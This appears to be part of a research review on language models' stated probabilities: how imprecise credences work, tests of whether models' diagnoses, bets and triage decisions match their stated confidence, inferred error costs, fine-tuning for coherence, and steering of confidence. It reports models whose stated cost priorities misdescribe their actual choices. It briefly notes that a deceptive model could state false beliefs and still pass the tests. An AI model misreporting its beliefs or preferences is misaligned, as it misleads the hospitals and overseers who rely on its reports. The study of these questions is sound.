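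A range of probabilities offers a middle position between a definite credence and none. If a model's preferences are missing over part of the scale, its credence can be indefinite over the same part. Ranges also have coherence rules. When exactly one answer on a list is right, the answers' lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and their upper probabilities to at least 1. Otherwise the person is open to a Dutch book.

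An observer's uncertainty can produce the same numbers. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.30, and all we know about their stakes is that k lies between 0.5 and 2. Their credence is then between 0.18 and 0.46. The forecaster may have an exact credence that we can't identify, and better measurement would narrow our range. It wouldn't narrow the ticket buyer's range, because the buyer has no exact price to find.

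Yang and colleagues use probability ranges to distinguish ignorance from indifference. Someone who has studied two evenly matched teams and someone who has never heard of either may both give each team a 50% chance of winning. The expert could give a range of 48% to 52%, and the novice 10% to 90%. In the simplest method, the model gives the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible one for each answer. Another method takes the lowest and highest probabilities from several models or several runs. In a third, the model scores how plausible each answer is, including the option that the right answer is not listed, and the scores need not add up to 1.

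The first test of the methods used puzzles in which GPT-5 mini had to work out a rule for changing letters from examples in the prompt. Randomly changing some letters to lower case made the examples noisier without making the rule harder to state. With 80 examples, the model's single stated confidence fell as the noise rose, but the width of its ranges hardly changed. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, while the uncertainty in its single number stayed high. We would expect this pattern if the ranges reflected missing knowledge and the single number reflected both missing knowledge and noise.

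The advantage was smaller on factual questions. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on MMLU-Pro and on the unambiguous questions from two open-ended sets, MAQA and AmbigQA. Each test used 200 questions and five repetitions.

| Model and dataset | Single probability | Stated range | Range from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
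| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Asking for a range made almost no difference for GPT-5 and improved discrimination by 0.04 to 0.05 for Gemini. Taking the range from five runs was slightly better for GPT-5 and unreliable for Gemini.

Choosing between answers with probability ranges also requires a decision rule. Suppose a model gives answer A a range of 0.40 to 0.50 and answer B a range of 0.30 to 0.70. The maximin rule picks A, which has the higher lower probability. The maximax rule picks B, which has the higher upper probability, and so does a comparison of the midpoints. On AmbigQA, the maximin rule matched the models' own answers most often, ahead of maximax and two rules based on single probabilities. This suggests that a model's answers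 are most closely connected with the lower end of the range. The comparison with expected utility is less clear, because Yang and colleagues obtained its probabilities differently, from answers to clarified versions of the question. The match might also occur because a model gives the highest lower bound to the answer it already favours.

These experiments score ranges against the correct answers and against the models' own answers. They don't test whether a model that states a range of 0.30 to 0.45 would refuse to buy or sell at 40 cents, as the classical reading of a range implies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the stated uncertainty is roughly rational and can't fully verify this. The endpoints of a range are also as susceptible to anchoring and rounding as a single stated probability.

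A wide range can also avoid error by being uninformative. A range from 0 to 1 is compatible with any credence, so it doesn't help with a decision. In the fraud example, suppose a model puts the chance of fraud at 4% to 10%. If missing a fraud is 15.7 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking the payment is 6%, which lies inside the range, so the bank can't decide from the range alone. If missing a fraud is 30 times as bad, the threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%, and every probability in the range supports blocking the payment.

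## Tests of stated probabilities against what models choose

Ramsey and Savage derived probabilities from choices alone. With a language model, a researcher can ask for a probability in one fresh context and a decision about the same case in another, then check whether the two are consistent. Khurram Yamin of Carnegie Mellon University led four of the six studies described here, and two of those four use the same cases and models. Agreement among these four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies by separate teams.

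### What the choices should look like

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that a model's decisions must meet if its stated probabilities guide them. We can call these conditions sufficiency and monotonicity.

Sufficiency means once we know the stated probability, the decision gives no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 60 of them are ill. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 50 as ill and 50 as healthy. If 30 patients in each group are ill, the diagnoses add nothing to the 60%. If 40 of the first group are ill and 20 of the second, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated probability. In this second case, predicting 60% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24, while predicting 80% for the first group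 and 40% for the second gives 0.20, which is 17% lower.

Monotonicity means that as the stated probability of illness rises, choices shift towards the actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. If u(a, ill) is the utility of action a when the patient is ill, let:

dₐ = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy)

If qₐ(p) is the probability of choosing action a when the stated probability is p, the condition for any p below p′ is:

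Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ

Suppose d is 0 for diagnosing health, 0.5 for declining to diagnose and 1 for diagnosing illness. A model that chooses these actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time when it states a 20% probability of illness has an average d of 0.2. If it chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time when it states a 60% probability, the average is 0.65. The average therefore rises with the stated probability, as it should.

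Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rationality. A strict maximiser of expected utility always takes the best action, which is too much to ask of a program that draws its words at random. Yamin and colleagues allow an agent whose choice probabilities q maximise:

Σₐ qₐ × [p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy)] − C(q)

C is a convex function that can represent randomness in the choice or a reluctance to depart from a default policy. With one form of C, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the expected utilities. The patient's details enter the formula only through p, so two patients with the same p get the same choice probabilities. Any remaining difference between their diagnoses is due to chance and carries no information about who is ill, so sufficiency holds. Monotonicity follows because a higher p raises the expected utility of each action in proportion to its d.

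Conversely, a model that passes both tests behaves exactly like some near-rational agent whose credence is the stated probability. If sufficiency holds, a list of choice probabilities for each stated probability fully describes how the decisions relate to the outcomes. If monotonicity also holds, a result from convex analysis guarantees that some utility function and some C would produce that list. So no stricter test is possible for someone who sees only the answers and assumes nothing about the utilities.

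Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model's stated probabilities are sincere. Suppose a model always states half its credence and diagnoses illness when its credence is above 50%. Its diagnoses switch at a stated 25%, so it looks like a model that believes the probabilities it states and considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. A model that always declines to diagnose passes the weak form of both tests, even though its decisions don't depend on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as a failure to refute the stated belief and note that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

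### Where preference stability returns

We can run the tests without knowing the model's utility function, but we must assume that utility depends only on the action and the outcome, and does not change from patient to patient. Without this assumption, any set of decisions would pass, because we could say of each patient that the model preferred the diagnosis it gave. The tests therefore may not fully answer the objection that a model's preferences are too unstable to reveal its credences.

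A failure therefore has two possible explanations. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and the older patients in the group are ill more often. If the model diagnoses more of the older patients, it may have a higher credence for them than it states, or it may consider a missed diagnosis worse in an older patient. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Yamin and colleagues count any part of the decision that predicts the outcome as belief. This convention is reasonable, but it assumes that preferences are stable within the task and doesn't test whether they are. That assumption is still far weaker than assuming stability across all subjects.

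### Results for medical diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. Two used real data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used patients generated from a pediatric specialist's probability models of fever and infant crying. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

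All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a program to predict the outcome from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second input. The table shows how much this reduced the squared error:

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
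| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the stated probability usually contained most of the information about the patient that the decision did, except for heart disease. Llama's decisions on diabetes contained much more information than its stated probabilities.

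Sufficiency can fail even if the model isn't hiding anything. Models favour round numbers, so a model may report credences of 68% and 72% as "70%" but give different diagnoses. Stated probabilities also vary between runs, so a decision based on a steadier internal estimate would add information to any single report. Recalibration did not solve the problem because it adds no information about the patient.

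The results for monotonicity were better. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and looked for values of d that made the average rise from each group to the next. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear rise throughout, and six were compatible with a flat or rising pattern. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, by a small margin. The test is lenient because it uses the most favourable utilities. A model that diagnosed illness mainly when its stated probability was low would also pass, because its choices would fit utilities that favour wrong diagnoses.

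The researchers also tested whether models stated different probabilities when given a different reason for the question. One prompt told the model that its answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the answers by about as much as they varied when the ordinary prompt was repeated. Llama's answers changed considerably more. Squared-error scoring rewards truthful reports, so the stable answers are some evidence that GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not distorting their probabilities for another purpose. That evidence is limited because mentioning a scoring rule in a prompt is a weak incentive.

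The last check used the rule of total probability. A model might give a patient a 30% chance of heart disease when it doesn't know a certain test result, 50% if the result is high and 20% if it is low. If it considers both results equally likely, its first answer should have been 35%. The models' errors on this check were typically much larger than those of an ordinary statistical predictor, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one. A model can therefore use a probability to make decisions in one task even if that probability is inconsistent with others it gives.

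### Bets, searches and challenges from users

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models which utility function to use, whereas the diagnosis study allowed any. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not describe current models.

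The researchers first offered each model $100 to bet on a fair coin, with the market price of heads at 25 or 75 cents for a ticket paying $1. With linear utility, the best bet is the whole $100 on the cheaper side. With logarithmic utility, the best share of the money to put on an outcome with probability p and price m is:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

For heads at 25 cents, this is 0.25 / 0.75, or $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models gave exactly the right bets. Every model except Gemma always picked the right side.

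The main test used Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues obtained a probability from each model, through token probabilities or a stated percentage. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Models bet on the side their own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimal bets than betting nothing would have been.

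The market price is evidence, so a model that sees it may reasonably revise its estimate toward the price. Such a revision would explain smaller bets but not bets on the wrong side. If a model gives an event a 70% probability and the price is 50 cents, any compromise between the two is still above 50%, so "yes" is still the better bet. Random variation in the elicited probability could lead to a bet on the wrong side when the probability is close to the price, but Pal and colleagues also found models betting against predictions they had made with high confidence.

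One possible cause is that models bet on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and a price of 80 cents, "no" is the better bet even though "yes" is more likely. The coin test could not reveal this mistake because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. Still, the bets weren't random, since each model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 0.9.

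In another experiment, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliable and told models to use it only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between confidence and the rate of answering without a search, which did not require them to assume a correct threshold for being unsure. The correlation would be 1 if every rise in confidence made a search less likely. Most correlations were positive but well below 1, and they were close to 0 for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

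In the third setting, the user told the model that its answer was wrong. The objection may justify changing an answer, but a consistent model should change its least confident answers first. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to this pattern, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

Calibration poorly predicted whether models acted in line with their confidence. Across the experiments, consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. For bets based on token probabilities, the correlation with calibration was negative. These estimates are imprecise because only seven models were tested.

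### Costs inferred from diagnoses

Researchers set the payoffs in a bet, but a model making a diagnosis has to weigh the possible errors itself. Researchers can infer those weights from its choices, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same four models and medical tasks as in the diagnosis tests above.

They assumed three costs: F for diagnosing illness in a healthy patient, M for missing an illness and D for deferring. With a stated probability p of illness, the expected costs are:

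diagnose illness: (1 − p) × F

rule out illness: p × M

defer: D

Suppose a model rules out illness below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between. Let D, M and F be the losses from deferring, missing an illness and raising a false alarm. The model is indifferent at each boundary, so D = 0.125 × M and D = 0.5 × F. A missed illness is then four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions have no sharp boundaries, so Yamin and colleagues fitted the losses with a softmax model in which actions with lower expected loss are more likely. Only the ratios between losses are meaningful.

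They also asked the models what ratios they would use, both in general and for a specific patient. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probability, gave the decision that the model actually made:

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with the model's probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
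| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

The models' stated preferences about how bad each kind of error is poorly matched their choices. They said a missed illness was worse than a false alarm by a larger margin than their choices implied. A hospital that asked a model about its priorities before using it would get a misleading answer.

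The inferred costs have an unfair advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were meant to explain. Even so, they explained Llama's decisions almost no better than the costs stated for the patient. Some models also deferred almost every time on certain tasks, so a rule that always recommends deferral would match most of those decisions whether or not the models weighed any costs.

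The last column of the table raises a deeper problem for inference from choices. When the prompt included the model's own stated probability from another conversation, its decisions fitted the inferred costs much better, but those costs changed. The models deferred less, as if deferral had a higher cost. Adding the true probability had a similar effect.

Yamin and colleagues used these results to test whether a model's beliefs and preferences behave like separate parts. They predicted how much a true probability would improve the model's decisions if its belief changed but its preferences stayed the same. These predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they also replaced the old preferences with ones fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of that increase is automatic, because the second set of predictions uses the same decisions it is tested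 against.

The researchers conclude that supplying a probability changes a model's effective preferences. Alternatively, the models may have based their original decisions on something other than the stated probability, and started using the number only when it appeared in the prompt. The costs inferred from those decisions would then be wrong because the inference used the wrong probability. The experiment doesn't resolve this old difficulty of separating probability from utility. Ordinary noise is a less likely explanation, because random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%.

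### Emergency triage

Newer models followed stated costs more closely in a study of emergency triage. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three levels of reasoning. They used 1,248 versions of medical cases that doctors had written for an earlier evaluation of the consumer service ChatGPT Health. In separate conversations, each model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care and decided whether to send the patient to an emergency department.

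When there are only two actions, as in the bank-fraud example, how bad each error is determines a single probability threshold. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%.

When models were not told how bad each kind of error would be, the inferred ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. The ratios varied widely between models and changed with the reasoning level within the same model. Someone who switches to a longer reasoning setting to get better medical judgment may therefore also change how much weight the model gives to missed emergencies.

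The researchers then stated ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 in ordinary language. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed them closely over most of the range, as did GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded. The Claude models always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. In the earlier diagnosis experiments, GPT-5 with high reasoning moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. Newer models may not be the only reason for the improvement, because triage has two actions and diagnosis had three.

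On a set of 64 clear emergencies and 512 non-emergencies, the stated probabilities ranked patients well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for the models with high reasoning. But most of the models were poorly calibrated. The relative harms inferred from a model's decisions describe how it acts on its own probabilities, and a hospital also needs to know whether those probabilities are too low. Suppose a model refers any patient it gives more than a 20% chance of being an emergency. Its decisions imply that a missed emergency is four times as bad as a needless referral. But if it gives many real emergencies only 15%, it will still miss them.

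A single threshold did not fully explain ChatGPT Health's decisions. The service caught only about 48% of the clear emergencies while needlessly referring about 10% of the other patients. Yamin and colleagues compared it with GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used. Referring patients based on GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same rate of needless referrals. The service's decisions were therefore worse than the available information allowed, whatever fixed weight is given to a missed emergency relative to a needless referral. The comparison is approximate because the company has not disclosed the service's instructions and settings.

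Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50% without increasing needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally increase them, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions fit its stated probabilities better. A hospital could get more predictable decisions by collecting the model's probabilities and applying a threshold outside the model, using cases its doctors have reviewed to choose that threshold.

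### When payoffs change the probability

All the inferences about costs assume that models base their decisions on the probability elicited without payoffs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this assumption in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026). They used six small models, three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters. The test had 200 cases from 20 subjects, including finance, medicine and education. Each case appeared with five pairs of costs and in eight kinds of description, such as insurance, trading or a direct statement of the losses.

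One case concerns a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses in two semesters. The model has to decide whether to offer academic support. Support for a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100, and failing to help one who drops out costs 1,000. The threshold for offering support is the cost of needless support divided by the sum of the two costs:

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

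Suppose a model estimates a 15% chance that a student will drop out. Offering support then has an expected loss of 0.85 × 100 = 85, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.15 × 1,000 = 150. The model should offer support even though it estimates that the student will probably stay. If the losses of 100 and 1,000 were swapped, the threshold for offering support would be 90.9%, so even an 80% chance of dropping out would not justify it.

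The chance of dropping out is the same whatever the costs are, so the stated probability should not change when they appear. Yamin and colleagues compared the average of five answers without payoffs with the answer given alongside the decision. Some difference is inevitable when answers vary at random. If σ₁ is the spread of answers at the time of the decision and σ₀ the spread of answers without payoffs, the average difference from randomness alone is about:

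√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₀²/5)

If both spreads are 0.10, this is 0.087, so a measured difference of 0.22 would leave √(0.22² − 0.087²) = 0.20 that randomness doesn't explain. The untrained models had unexplained shifts of 0.16 to 0.24 when they answered directly and 0.10 to 0.27 when the prompt asked for reasoning or gave a worked example. Shifts this large could easily move a case across a threshold.

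The models also contradicted the probability they had written in the same reply in a quarter to a half of their decisions when they answered directly, and larger models were barely better. Written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for the three most capable configurations, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. Many of the errors in direct answers therefore look like failures to do the calculation, which is a different problem from having no credence or unstable preferences.

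These results are a reason not to infer costs from the choices of small models. They apply less clearly to the larger models in the diagnosis study, where eliciting probabilities with explicit costs in the prompt gave similar inferred ratios. But the problem is hard to rule out for any untested model, because the inference produces a neat cost ratio even if the probability has changed.

### What fine-tuning repaired

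Yamin and colleagues then trained the small models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected loss. The training answers used the model's own average probability, not the true outcome, so the training aimed for consistency rather than better predictions. One version learned to give only the probability and decision, and another learned to write out the calculation.

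Training the short answers reduced contradictions for every model in every part of the test. The improvement carried over to new subjects. Five of the six models had error rates within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar subjects, and the sixth had a lower error rate on the new ones. The models did worse on new kinds of payoff description, still contradicting themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as betting and trading.

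When they wrote out their calculations, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models chose wrongly on fewer than 2% of problems with the kinds of descriptions used in training. On a kind of description left out of training, three of the six models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason. They had learned to do the calculation but did not always recognise the payoffs in an unfamiliar story.

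The stability of the probabilities showed the opposite pattern, transferring better to new payoff descriptions than to new subjects. Training short answers reduced the unexplained shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. A new payoff description increased the shift by at most 0.02, while a new subject doubled or tripled it. A user who wants both skills therefore has to test new subjects and new descriptions separately.

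A further test replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student case, the prompt mentioned that the intervention takes about 45 minutes instead of giving the cost of unnecessary support. The decision threshold can't be calculated without that cost, so the right response is to give the probability, name the missing information and make no decision. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing on only 11% to 43% of problems. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

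After the same training, models still made the wrong decision in 12% to 27% of problems where all the costs were present. Yamin and colleagues therefore used one trained model to check whether each problem was complete, and passed the complete ones to a second model trained only on the calculation. This combination got 88% to 99% of all problems right for five of the six models. It could still make bad decisions that were consistent with its own probabilities. If a model wrongly gives the student a 2% chance of dropping out, it will correctly calculate from that number that support is not worthwhile.

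### Changing confidence inside the model

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its choices cannot show that one causes the other, because a difficult question might lower the model's confidence and separately make it avoid answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment that changed the internal activity associated with confidence and observed whether the model's choices changed.

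The researchers first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured their confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the models abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64% to 69%. Its earlier confidence, measured from token probabilities after temperature scaling, predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. When its confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

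For the causal test, the researchers recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on questions where it was very confident and on questions where it was less confident. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in the model's confidence in the options accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how it turned confidence into a choice accounted for 26%.

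The intervention shows that this internal activity affects abstention, but it is less clear that the activity represents confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the signal they used to change abstention already included the tendency to abstain. A cleaner test would have used a signal from the first round, when models could not abstain.

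The experiment also varied the rule for answering. Models had to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. If c is GPT-4o's confidence in per cent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly:

1.80 × c − 97.6

When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time even though the threshold for answering was only 46%. It may treat wrong answers as especially bad, or the confidence computed from its token probabilities may differ from whatever it compares with the threshold. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

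Stated confidence was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models tested it helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability. Stated confidence can therefore carry information about what a model will do that its answer probabilities miss. The models answered in single tokens without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that reason before deciding.
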